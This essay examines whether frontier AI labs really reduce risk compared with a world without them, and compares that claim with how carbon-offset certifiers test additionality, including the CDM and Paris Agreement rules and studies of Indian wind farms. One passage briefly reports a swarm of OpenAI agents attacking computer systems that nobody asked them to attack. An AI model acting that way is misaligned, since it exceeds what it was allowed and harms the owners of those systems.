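# Testing the claim that building frontier AI makes outcomes better than if others built it

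## What do AI companies claim, and compared with what?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Some of their leaders think the technology could end in disaster. They usually defend building it by arguing that others would build it anyway, and that the world is safer with their company taking part than without it. The clearest current version comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company working in the right way could reduce AI's total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

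In its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Because Anthropic acknowledges these risks, it cannot simply call its product safe and has to argue that things would be worse without the company.

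The world without Anthropic is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if someone had not taken some action. Every action has many counterfactuals, so a claimed effect means little until the claimant picks one as the baseline for measuring it. Amodei's phrase could refer to several. Anthropic might never have started, in which case its founders would probably have gone on working elsewhere in AI. It might close tomorrow and leave its customers and engineers to its rivals. Or it might exist as a research and campaigning group that trains no frontier models. The company could lower the risk compared with one of these baselines and raise it compared with another.

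OpenAI's effect depends on whether the comparison is with a world where it disappeared or one where it was never founded. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, quotes a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in his *Complaint* (2024) against the company. In November 2023, during a struggle for control of OpenAI, Nadella said it would not matter "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow", because Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability". That may have been true of a disappearance in 2023. But Microsoft held those rights because OpenAI had licensed its models to Microsoft, so it would not have had them if nobody had founded OpenAI.

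People in carbon markets have dealt with claims of this form for more than twenty years. A developer who sells offset credits, each representing one tonne of greenhouse gas that a project avoided or removed, has to show that the reduction would not have happened without the credits. This property is called additionality, and researchers have measured how often the tests for it went wrong.

Amodei's sentence is also conditional. It begins "If our company operated in this way", and "this way" covers technical methods for shaping how AI behaves, safeguards against misuse, a pace slow enough to get things right, and careful lobbying for rules. So the sentence states the theory on which the founders started the company. Amodei makes a stronger claim later, when he writes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy". In support, he says that the company has at many points given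 up revenue or part of its commercial lead. That is evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice commercial gain for its principles, but it does not on its own show whether the total risk fell as a result.

### Who the "others" have been since 2015

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and wrote that "we should fight it". According to Musk's *Complaint*, he and Altman spent part of that spring preparing an open letter to the US government about AI.

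On 25 May Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record. Musk quotes it in both his original complaint and his *First Amended Complaint* (2024), each time without the word "anyway", although the second document cites the email as an exhibit. The full wording makes the baseline plainer, but the omission changes little because "if it's going to happen" already assumes the outcome.

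The baseline in that email is a world where Google develops the technology first. Another possible baseline would have been a world where the same two people put their money and reputations behind regulation and built nothing. Altman did promise that the new lab would "aggressively support all regulation", but a month later, in an email in the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he advised holding "the regulation letter" until the lab was under way.

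OpenAI's own account of its founding also centres on Google. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) describes a dinner in July 2015 at which the founders discussed whether a new project could become and stay competitive with DeepMind, Google's AI company. The lab opened that December as a nonprofit. Two months later, Musk wrote to his co-founders that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reporting on the trial, described evidence that Musk and Altman had agreed to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies that controlled AI work at Google and Facebook. Musk gave the jury a more personal reason, testifying that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Fortune (2026) reports that he dated this exchange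 to 2015, but his own complaint dates it to 2013.

Musk also testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI. If he was right, "anyway" in 2015 meant that Google would build AI with few or no serious rivals, and the founders were objecting to who would control the technology. They changed that situation by starting a second serious lab.

OpenAI later wrote the comparison into its Charter, its statement of principles. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with matching values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety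 Risks*). This clause is unusually useful because it gives a condition under which the argument would stop supporting OpenAI's own work.

By 2017 the founders had begun to fear other people as well. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the founders, wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but that the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too. Musk had also started to worry about China. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote that July. This fear does not fit well with the argument that the technology was coming regardless, because China could take a system from OpenAI only if OpenAI had built it first.

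In his lawsuit, Musk presents OpenAI itself as the danger, alleging that it is refining AGI "to maximize profits for Microsoft, rather than for the benefit of humanity". By then he had started a competitor, xAI. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, he made xAI a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because he sees AGI as an existential threat. That reason explains xAI's legal form, but it is not a claim that the world is safer with xAI in it. OpenAI's lawyers say Musk wanted a rival that would take the lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". Both sides were writing to win a case, so neither filing is good evidence of motive.

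Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic does not name any company in its version of the argument. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape the values of its Claude models, calls the company's position "a calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". Amodei also makes a comparison with authoritarian states. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, he said one reason against a pause was the need to keep such states from building AI first.

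The feared rival has changed from Google to OpenAI to an unnamed class of careless developers together with authoritarian governments, while the inference has stayed the same. This could be innocent, because the field did change. "Others will build it" was a much safer assumption in 2026, when there were many developers, than when Altman made it about one. But the size of the claimed benefit depends on who the replacement is. Keeping a lead from a dictatorship matters much more than keeping it from a company with a slightly weaker testing programme, and an argument that switches between the two overstates the benefit by combining the importance of the first with the likelihood of the second.

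### Four claims that need separate evidence

The argument bundles together four claims:

1. Others would build comparable systems at about the same time.
2. This company builds them more safely than whoever would have taken its place.
3. Its presence makes the other builders safer.
4. Its presence does not speed up or worsen the race by more than the safety it adds.

A company can be right about some of these claims and still be wrong overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without the company. Its own careful work lowers the risk by one percentage point and its example to others lowers it by another, but its presence speeds up the whole field, which raises the risk by three points. The risk is then 11%, even though the company is the safest builder in the industry and its rivals have learned from it.

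The natural way to test the claim that others would have built the systems is to check when rivals reached the same capability and whether they had the money, chips and staff to do it alone. But the dates are misleading if the rivals learned from the company. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind's papers "explicitly state they directly used our algorithms". OpenAI also borrowed from Google, since its language models are based on the Transformer, a design that Google invented. A rival's system that appears six months later therefore shows that others could follow, but not that they would have built one without help.

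OpenAI's founders did not agree on the timetable either. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years. Sutskever answered the same day that nobody could build AI yet, because "we lack key ideas". If DeepMind was two years from success, there was little time for anything except a rival lab. There was more time for regulation if the key ideas were missing, and a new lab full of excellent researchers might find them.

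To show that it is safer, a developer needs to be compared on the same tests, preferably by outsiders, with the company that would likely replace it. Being safer than the most careless company in the industry proves little if Google would have picked up the customers. Amodei lists things that one could check: what safeguards a developer has, how it tests them, how well it can see what a model is doing inside, and whether it will hold a model back. A reputation for being careful is a poor substitute for these checks. After a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

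Amodei claims that a leading company's safety practices pull its competitors towards higher standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Checking this would mean showing that the practice began at Anthropic, that rivals adopted it later, and that they did so for this reason and not because of a new law or an accident of their own. So far the evidence is Amodei's own testimony, and his company gets the credit.

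The claim about the race is the hardest for the companies to defend, and Amodei concedes part of the case against it. He writes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Testing the claim would require comparing rivals' earlier plans with what they did after the company moved, including whether they spent more, cut testing short or launched sooner. Rivals reacted to OpenAI from the start. On the day it launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at the new lab "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Higher salaries don't necessarily mean faster research, but they do show that a new competitor changes what the others do. Any baseline that assumes the others would have acted the same way without the company will miss this effect.

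Staying slightly behind the frontier is one way to limit the damage. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later released models that did. Amodei says the race to the top still works from behind, but less powerfully. The dispute therefore depends on two unmeasured quantities, how much influence over safety a company loses by coming second and how much acceleration the world avoids.

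The same reasoning applies to how fast a company develops frontier AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would carry out the rest of its plan for slower progress only once the whole industry joined in. In November Amodei announced some voluntary first steps. Slowing down alone gives up influence and gains the world little time if rivals would continue at full speed. But if they would slow down too, the case for waiting fails, and the company's expectation that rivals will keep going has become part of the reason they do.

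Critics who say the world would be safer without a particular company also need a baseline, because they are describing a world that nobody can observe. They have to show that the harm from an extra competitor outweighs whatever the company adds in safety. Showing that the company's models are dangerous is not enough, because the models of a company that took its place might be worse.

Companies also point to what AI could do for people. In the same September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* names biomedical innovation as the likely source of its "biggest humanitarian benefits". This argument is about whether AI is worth its risks, while the four claims are about whether one company's presence reduces those risks. The two are also in tension. If others would build the same systems at about the same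 time, most of the cures would come without this company, and it can take credit only for making them arrive sooner or work better. Any time it saves by speeding up AI also has to be counted as acceleration.

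## How does offset certification test whether something would have happened anyway?

Offset certifiers ask whether a particular project, such as a wind farm or a system to burn the methane leaking from a landfill, needed the income from credits to go ahead. This question is narrower than the one AI companies raise about themselves. Buyers count the credits against their own emissions, so certifying a project that would have happened anyway can raise total emissions.

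Suppose an airline could cut its emissions by 1,000 tonnes but buys 1,000 credits from a wind farm instead. If the farm exists only because of the credits, total emissions are the same as if the airline had made the cut. But if the developer would have built the farm anyway, total emissions are 1,000 tonnes higher. The Carbon Offset Guide, a reference site on the quality of credits, warns that buying such credits in place of cutting one's own emissions "will make climate change worse". If the buyer was never going to cut its emissions, buying the credits wastes its money but doesn't increase emissions.

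The Carbon Offset Guide treats a project as additional only if the chance to sell credits played a "make or break" role in the decision to build it. People often call a project additional because emissions are lower than they would be without it, which the guide points out is a mistake. Almost any wind farm on a coal-heavy grid meets that condition, including one that investors would have been happy to build for the electricity alone.

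Only the developer knows whether the project depended on credits, and every developer who wants credits has a reason to say it did. Certifiers therefore look for outside evidence, such as a law that already required the project or similar projects built without credits. Because this evidence is imperfect, the Guide recommends treating additionality as a probability, even though certifiers have to decide yes or no.

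### The Clean Development Mechanism's five steps

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let developers in poorer countries sell credits to richer countries. The UN's climate change body, UNFCCC, adopted the first version of its additionality test in 2004. Version 7 of the *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality*, from November 2012, has five steps, numbered 0 to 4.

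Step 0 is optional. If a developer shows that the project is the first of its kind, the project counts as additional and the developer can skip the remaining steps. UNFCCC's *Combined tool to identify the baseline scenario and demonstrate additionality*, a companion document, defines a project as first if its technology differs from every other technology already operating commercially in the area, normally the whole country, that could deliver the same output. The developer must also accept credits for no more than ten years, with no renewal. The rationale is that a kind of project nobody has built probably would not be built without help. But someone has to be first to use a profitable technology too. The definition is also generous, because plants in different size classes can count as different technologies. A country's first large wind farm might therefore qualify even if small ones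 are already running.

In Step 1, the developer lists the realistic alternatives. The list must include building the same project without credits and, where it applies, leaving things as they are. The other alternatives depend on who is investing. A coal-fired power station is a realistic alternative for a public utility but may not be for a company that builds only wind farms.

The developer then rules out every alternative that would break the law. If the project is the only legal option left, it is not additional, because the developer would have had to do it anyway. An alternative that breaks a law can stay on the list if the authorities systematically fail to enforce that law and people widely ignore it. This exception makes sense if the aim is to predict what would have happened, but it also lets a country keep its projects eligible for credits by not enforcing its own environmental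 laws.

After that, the developer completes Step 2, Step 3, or both. Step 2 tests whether the project would have been a good investment without credits, and Step 3 tests whether it faced some other barrier. A project that passes either one goes on to Step 4, which checks how common such projects already are.

### Would the project have paid for itself?

Investment analysis is easiest when a project has no income except credits. Burning landfill gas without selling the energy costs money and earns nothing apart from credits, so a developer only has to show that at least one alternative is cheaper. Most projects have other income, so their developers compare the project's return either with the returns on the alternatives or with a benchmark, the minimum return that investors would expect.

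Take a wind farm that costs 100 to build and earns 12 a year for 15 years, ignoring taxes and running costs. Its rate of return, r, is the interest rate at which those 15 payments are together worth exactly what the farm cost:

100 = 12 × [1 − (1 + r)^−15] / r

Without credits, the return is about 8.4%. If investors in that country require 10%, they will not build the wind farm. Credits worth 2 a year raise the income to 14 and the return to about 11.1%. On these figures, the wind farm passes the test because investors would build it only with the credits.

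Now suppose the developer reports an income of 12 but privately expects 13.5. At 13.5, the return without credits is about 10.5%, so the developer would have built the farm anyway and the project should fail. Understating the income by a ninth lets it pass, and all of its credits are then for emission cuts that would have happened without them.

| Annual income | Return | Compared with a 10% benchmark |
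|---|---|---|
| 12 (reported, without credits) | 8.4% | Below |
| 14 (reported, with credits) | 11.1% | Above |
| 13.2 (reported income plus 10%, without credits) | 10.1% | Above |
| 13.5 (what the developer really expects, without credits) | 10.5% | Above |

The test depends on what the developer expected when it decided to build. UNFCCC's *Investment analysis* (2022), which sets out the CDM's detailed rules for this step, requires the figures that applied at the time of the investment decision. If the developer honestly expected 12 and electricity prices then rose, the project was still additional, because without credits nobody would have built it. An auditor who finds ten years later that the income was 13.5 therefore cannot tell from that figure alone whether the developer lied about its expectations or was lucky.

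The main protection against bad forecasts is sensitivity analysis, in which the developer changes the important inputs and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Version 7 of the CDM tool requires it to hold for "a realistic range of assumptions". UNFCCC's *Investment analysis* (2025), the version for the newer Paris Agreement mechanism, is more specific. By default, developers must vary any input that makes up more than 20% of total costs or revenue by at least 10% in each direction. If the return reaches the benchmark in any of these cases, the project is not additional.

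The example wind farm fails this test even if the developer is telling the truth. Raising the income by 10%, to 13.2, gives a return of about 10.1%, and cutting the construction cost by 10% gives about 10.2%. So a rule that catches projects that only appeared to need their credits also rejects one that did need them. The test is also still easy to get around. If the developer had reported an income of 11.8 instead of 12, both variations would have left the return just under 10% and the wind farm would have passed. Even with a safety margin, only projects far above the benchmark need a large lie to pass.

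The benchmark matters as much as the forecast. A developer could admit to an income of 13.5 and still appear to need credits by claiming that it never invests for less than 12%. The CDM rules therefore require a market benchmark whenever another company could have built the project. UNFCCC explains that "the unwillingness of one investor" is not sufficient evidence, because it may reflect only that investor's subjective expectations. Under the Paris rules, a developer in this position must use the more conservative of its own benchmark and the market's. That is the lower one, because a low benchmark makes it harder to argue that the project would not have been worth building.

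In this step, version 7 of the CDM tool does not require a developer who uses investment analysis to show that credits bring the return up to the benchmark. If the wind farm's credits were worth only 0.5 a year, its return with credits would be about 9.1%, still below the 10% benchmark. A developer who built it anyway was evidently willing to accept a lower return, which casts doubt on the benchmark, or had some other reason to build. The original 2004 version of UNFCCC's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* ended with a step on the impact of registering the project for credits, but UNFCCC removed that step in 2007.

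### Barriers and common practice

A developer can instead argue that the project faced a barrier other than a poor return. For example, there may be no trained workers to run the equipment, no network to deliver the fuel, or no bank willing to lend in that country. The barrier must block the project but leave at least one alternative possible, and the credits must help overcome it. Anecdotes are not enough to prove this by themselves, though they can be used as supporting evidence.

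A project that fails the investment analysis can still qualify by showing that it faces barriers, which are much harder to check. Nearly every large project meets obstacles, and developers overcome most of them by spending money. A shortage of technicians, for example, might add the cost of a training programme. If the developer includes that cost in the investment analysis, an auditor can compare it with the income from credits. The auditor can't make that comparison if the developer describes the barrier only in words.

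Common practice analysis then serves as a check on whichever argument the developer has used. If many similar plants have gone up without credits, it is hard to believe that this one needs them. For several common types of project, including changes of fuel or technology, the *Combined tool* contains a formula. The developer counts the plants in the area that were already running when the project began and whose output is within 50% of the project's own. This number, which leaves out other CDM projects, is N_all. The number of those plants that use a different technology is N_diff. Then

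F = 1 − N_diff / N_all

so F is the share of plants that use a similar technology. The project is common practice, and therefore not additional, if F is greater than 0.2 and N_all − N_diff is greater than 3.

For example, a 50-megawatt wind farm might be planned in a country with 20 plants of between 25 and 75 megawatts, of which five are wind farms and 15 burn coal or gas. F is 1 − 15/20, or 0.25, and there are five similar plants, so the project fails both parts of the test.

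Small changes in the counting can reverse the result. If two of the five existing wind farms are themselves CDM projects, the developer leaves them out. N_all is then 18, F is about 0.17, the number of similar plants is three, and the project passes. The project may also pass if all five count but one received a subsidy that no longer exists. The UNFCCC definition of a different technology can cover differences in subsidies, regulations and other investment conditions, so the developer may be able to count that wind farm as a different technology. N_diff would then rise to 16 and F would fall to exactly 0.2, so the project would pass because F is not greater than 0.2.

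Leaving out projects that received credits is reasonable in principle, because they show what happens with credits and the question is what happens without them. But if almost every wind farm in a country applies for credits, few remain in the count, and wind power could become ordinary without ever being classed as "common practice".

For project types the formula does not cover, the developer describes similar projects and explains any "essential distinctions", such as an expired subsidy. The auditor must then judge whether those differences are enough to explain why the other projects did not need credits.

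### The Paris Agreement's version

Article 6.4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement set up a new UN crediting mechanism. Its general rules for this question are in UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, of which version 2.0 took effect on 21 May 2026. A project is additional under these rules if it meets three conditions:

1. It reduces emissions by more than any law or regulation requires.
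2. It avoids locking in levels of emissions, technologies or carbon-intensive practices that conflict with the mechanism's rules.
3. It would not have happened without the incentive from the mechanism, taking national policies into account.

The first condition exempts laws that use the mechanism itself to reach their goals. The third repeats the CDM's earlier test. Unlike the others, the lock-in condition does not depend on what would have happened otherwise. A power plant could replace a dirtier planned one, depend entirely on credits for its funding, and still fail because it would burn fossil fuel for decades.

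UNFCCC's *Analysis of lock-in risk*, a separate procedure that took effect on the same day, covers new installations but not repairs or modifications of existing ones. If the technology will last ten years or less, the developer can normally assume there is no risk of lock-in. Otherwise, the developer compares the project's emissions per unit of output with a limit that gets stricter as the expected lifetime increases. The limit depends on what people would normally build and on the cleanest feasible alternative, including technologies that developers could reasonably expect to become affordable within five years.

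Suppose that the business-as-usual power plant emits 800 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and that wind power, which emits almost nothing, is available. With the default settings, a plant with a lifetime of more than 25 years could emit at most about 160 kilograms per megawatt-hour to pass. A gas plant emitting 400 kilograms would fail, even though it would halve emissions compared with business as usual.

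For some kinds of project, the lock-in rules also require the developer to consider what other companies could build to supply the same product, not only its own options. UNFCCC gives the example of a company that specializes in one type of power plant. If that company dropped its project, others might build plants with lower emissions, so it cannot simply assume that its replacement would have been worse. By contrast, only a landfill's operator can install equipment there, so it makes sense to consider only the operator's options. When others could supply the product, the rules for a type of project may also require the developer to consider scale, for instance where one project would take so much of the market that it kept competitors out.

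Developers must analyze the law and lock-in. Investment analysis is the default test of whether a project needs credits. Developers who want to avoid it must explain why it is infeasible or inappropriate, and must still provide financial information. Barrier analysis is mainly for projects in individual households, such as efficient cooking stoves, and for small organizations without access to outside finance. Anecdotal evidence no longer counts. If developers can put a price on a barrier, they must include it in the investment analysis, which removes much of the freedom that the CDM allowed. For standardized products such as electricity, projects can also qualify by performing better than a set threshold, but only if projects that beat it are at least 90% likely to be additional.

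UNFCCC requires conservative assumptions throughout. For example, if the future electricity price is uncertain, a wind developer should either assume a price towards the high end, which makes the project look more profitable and so less in need of credits, or vary the price in the sensitivity analysis. The figures also have to match what the developer showed its own managers and lenders. This is a useful check because a developer who wants a loan has an incentive to tell the bank that the project will make money.

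A simple profitability test can make a government-supported project look additional even if it would have gone ahead without credits. UNFCCC describes a clean technology that costs $100 per unit of output where the polluting one costs $60, and a government that has promised to pay the $40 difference. If the company then earns $10 from credits, the government may pay only $30, and the project goes ahead with or without the credits. It would look additional because it would lose money without any support, but the credits have changed only who pays. When a project's public funding is worth more than its expected credits, the developer must show that public money would not have replaced the credits.

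In October 2025, the UN body in charge of the mechanism debated how strictly to test whether credits make a project possible. Its experts offered two options, according to Carbon Mechanisms' *Key outcomes of the 19th meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2025). Developers would have to show only that the project was not viable without credits, or also that credits made "the determining difference" to its financial performance. The members chose neither and asked for "credible evidence" that credits are needed to make the project possible. This is stricter than version 7 of the CDM tool, which did not require such evidence from developers who used investment analysis. But auditors must decide what is credible, and the members asked the experts to study how other crediting programmes handle the problem.

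The limits on common practice are lower too. UNFCCC's *Common practice analysis* (2025) suggests a threshold of around 3% of everything already installed, or around 10% of recent additions. The threshold for installed plants may not exceed 16%, or 20% in the least developed countries and small island states. The wind farm that passed the CDM test with three similar plants out of 18 (about 17%) would therefore fail in most countries. Developers also lose much of their freedom to leave credited projects out of the count, so a technology that spreads with the help of credits will now eventually count as common. They may exclude only projects registered in the previous five years or those with no savings or income apart from credits.

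Certifiers outside the UN use much the same tests. India's Bureau of Energy Efficiency requires legal and lock-in analysis and combines it with barrier, investment and common practice steps. Gold Standard, a private certifier, sets different limits in its *Common Practice Analysis* depending on how mature a technology is.

### Who decides, and how often

In the CDM, the developer makes its case in a project design document. An accredited auditing firm, paid by the developer, must check the data, assumptions and reasoning and record its conclusions. The CDM's Executive Board then decides whether to register the project.

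The Paris mechanism splits the work into two stages. First, someone such as a developer, auditor or research institution proposes a methodology, a set of rules for one type of project. UNFCCC staff and a panel of experts assess it, and the Supervisory Body approves or rejects it. Individual developers then apply the approved rules to their own projects, and auditors and UNFCCC staff check the results. Some questions can therefore be settled for a whole class of projects before any one developer's money depends on the answer. For example, UNFCCC prefers lock-in and barriers to be handled in the methodology, while developers or their governments have to do the legal analysis. This helps less when whoever proposes the rules also plans to use them.

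Some of the tests also have to be repeated. A developer that has done the legal analysis must repeat it no later than each renewal of the period in which the project earns credits, because a new law could by then require what the project does. The developer does not have to repeat the investment analysis, because that test concerns a decision it has already made. Rules that treat a whole class of projects as additional need an expiry date, for example after three years, and the investment and common practice tools themselves expire after five years.

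### How many credits should the project receive?

Additionality is a yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes, the next step is to work out how many tonnes of emissions the project saved. This requires a baseline, which is the emissions there would have been without the project. Subtracting the project's own emissions from the baseline gives the basic number of credits.

Suppose a wind farm that would not have been built without credits produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year. If the electricity it replaces would have caused 0.5 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour, the farm prevents 50,000 tonnes. But if the developer uses a baseline of 0.8 tonnes, the farm receives 80,000 credits, at one per tonne, and 30,000 of them represent no reduction in emissions. If the farm would have been built anyway, none of its credits represent a reduction, however accurate the baseline is.

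Both questions require a view about what would have happened, and the CDM's *Combined tool* answers them together. The developer ranks the alternatives that no barrier rules out, and the most financially attractive one becomes the baseline. If that is the project itself without credits, the project is not additional. If the sensitivity analysis doesn't clearly identify the most attractive alternative, the developer has to use the lowest-emission alternative to the project as the baseline, which keeps the number of credits down.

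The Paris mechanism allows a combined approach but has a separate standard for the quantity, UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*. Its procedure includes a conservative estimate of business as usual and a separate downward adjustment. UNFCCC explained in a draft that comparing the results keeps the final baseline below business as usual. Carbon Mechanisms reported that the mechanism's first approved methodology, for landfill gas, lowers the baseline further over time, so a landfill operator that burns the same amount of methane each year gradually earns fewer credits.

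## How many certified projects would have happened anyway?

Researchers who checked certified projects have found that most of the credits did not represent real reductions in emissions. The broadest review, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. It applied the results to 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued, and estimated that 812 million did not represent real reductions. It put the real share at less than 16%, although these two totals imply about 16.5%. The review also covered 51 studies of similar work that earned no credits, such as handing out efficient cooking stoves, but used them only to help explain the results.

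For each project, they compared the credits issued with the reduction it had probably achieved:

share of credits that were real = A × (B − P − L) / C

C is the number of credits, B is the baseline emissions, P is the project's own emissions, and L is leakage, the emissions the project causes elsewhere. A is additionality, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The wind farm in the earlier example, which received 80,000 credits for preventing 50,000 tonnes, would score 62.5% if it needed the credits and zero if it did not. Probst and colleagues averaged the scores for each type of project, giving more weight to projects with more credits.

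| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Projects behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 0% | 1,494 in China |
| Improved forest management | 0% | 106 in the United States |
| Efficient cooking stoves | 10.8% | 52 |
| Destroying SF6 | 16.4% | Two in Russia |
| Preventing deforestation | 24.7% | 48 |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68.3% | Two in the CDM, and others in Russia |

SF6 and HFC-23 are powerful greenhouse gases that some chemical plants produce as waste.

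The overall figure combines projects that did not need credits with projects that needed them but received too many, so it does not mean that 84% of the projects would have happened anyway. The two are mixed because few of the original studies measured every part of the formula. The wind study tested only additionality. The main study of cooking stoves recalculated how much fuel the stoves saved, but left additionality out. For forests at risk of clearance, researchers compared the project areas with similar land outside them, and Probst and colleagues multiplied the hectares saved by the carbon that developers said each hectare held.

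The zeros are less certain than they look. Researchers found no statistically significant reduction from Chinese wind farms or American forest management, and Probst and colleagues counted that as no reduction, though the researchers could have missed a small effect. The forest result also covers only projects under California's rules, and there were no suitable studies of credited hydropower, landfill gas or industrial energy efficiency. Even where the evidence is better, it is more informative about the average than about any one project. Two teams studied the same 26 deforestation projects and estimated the real share at 10.5% and 18.5%, but their scores for individual projects were only moderately correlated.

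Probst and colleagues did not deduct anything for forests that later burn down or for reductions that two projects both claim, so the true share for these projects may be even lower. They call 812 million a lower bound on the number of bad credits because other types of project probably have some too. That is reasonable for the number, but including other types could raise or lower the percentage.

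### Indian wind farms and the dominance test

The most direct evidence on whether projects needed their credits comes from a large study of Indian wind farms, *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025). Probst and colleagues left it out of their calculation because it gives only a minimum. The study identifies unnecessary credits without estimating how much money anyone expected to make.

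If investors put up a wind farm without credits, they must have expected it to pay. A more profitable wind farm in the same market would then have been worth building too, so it did not need credits. With V as a farm's expected profit without credits and R as the least that investors would accept, the argument is

V(credited farm) ≥ V(uncredited farm) ≥ R

Under the dominance test, a wind farm's credits count as clearly unnecessary if developers built another farm in the same state and year that had no credits, was no larger, had no better wind and was no closer to the electricity grid. State governments set the price of wind power, so farms in the same state and year earned the same amount per unit of electricity. Larger farms spread the fixed costs of planning over more turbines, windier sites generate more power, and shorter grid connections cost less and waste less electricity.

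In 2011, for example, a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in the state of Gujarat, with support from the CDM. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without it. The Surajbari site was expected to produce about 5% less power per megawatt and was three miles farther from a substation. If Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi almost certainly was too.

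Calel and colleagues applied the test to 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits. They classed 257 of these (54%) as clearly not needing the credits. Those farms accounted for 52% of the credits, about 27 million out of 53 million. The CDM's database lacked credit figures for about half the farms, so they estimated the missing figures from the farms' size. Counting every missing figure as zero gives 21 million out of 41 million, almost the same share.

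The 52% is a lower bound because a farm can be profitable without credits even if nobody built a worse one nearby that year. A credited farm that was smaller than every uncredited farm in its state would not be counted, even if its owner expected a large profit without credits. Gaps in the data also tend to reduce the count, since a credited farm cannot be compared with an uncredited one that is missing from the data. India was also a favourable place for the CDM, because it had almost no wind power in 2000 and analysts expected credits to make a large difference there.

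The method needs some uncredited projects for comparison. Calel and colleagues considered studying China but could not find any wind farms there without CDM support. However, the Chinese study that Probst and colleagues used compared credited farms with others.

### Worse than a lottery?

Calel and colleagues compared the CDM's choices with a lottery. They had a computer pick the same number of farms each year at random, and repeated this 100,000 times. In about two-thirds of the draws, the lottery picked fewer clearly unnecessary farms than the CDM had. Measured by credits, the lottery did better in 99.6% of draws, because the CDM had favoured large farms.

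A lottery would still be a poor way to award credits, since developers had built every uncredited farm in the draw without credits. The comparison shows only that the CDM's screening favoured farms that plainly did not need help. Among 124 farms that went ahead after their applications failed, 43% would have counted as clearly not needing credits, compared with 54% of the farms whose applications succeeded. Calel and colleagues attribute this partly to the Indian authority that approved applications, which looked for contributions to sustainable development. Big farms in windy places contribute more, but they are also the most likely to make money.

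The obvious objection is that credited farms may have had hidden costs. Perhaps the Jangi developer had trouble getting permits, or paid more for its turbines. Calel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis under stricter conditions:

| Condition | Credited farms classed as unnecessary | Their credits (millions) | Draws in which a lottery did better, by credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 54% | 27.0 | 99.6% |
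| Compare only with farms finished in the previous 12 months | 54% | 26.7 | 99.5% |
| Exclude uncredited farms whose developers already had CDM support | 44% | 22.5 | 95% |
| Require two worse uncredited farms | 31% | 14.4 | 80% |
| Require the same turbine manufacturer | 27% | 6.5 | 59% |
| Require the same village | 13% | 4.2 | 70% |
| Count only part of each farm as unnecessary | 54% | 8.3 | 28% |

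The smaller numbers do not necessarily mean that more farms needed credits. For example, the test could not flag anything in the many villages that had no uncredited farm for comparison. But the lottery's advantage nearly vanishes when the turbines must come from the same manufacturer, and it disappears in the last row. The evidence that many credits went to farms that did not need them is therefore stronger than the evidence that the CDM did worse than a lottery.

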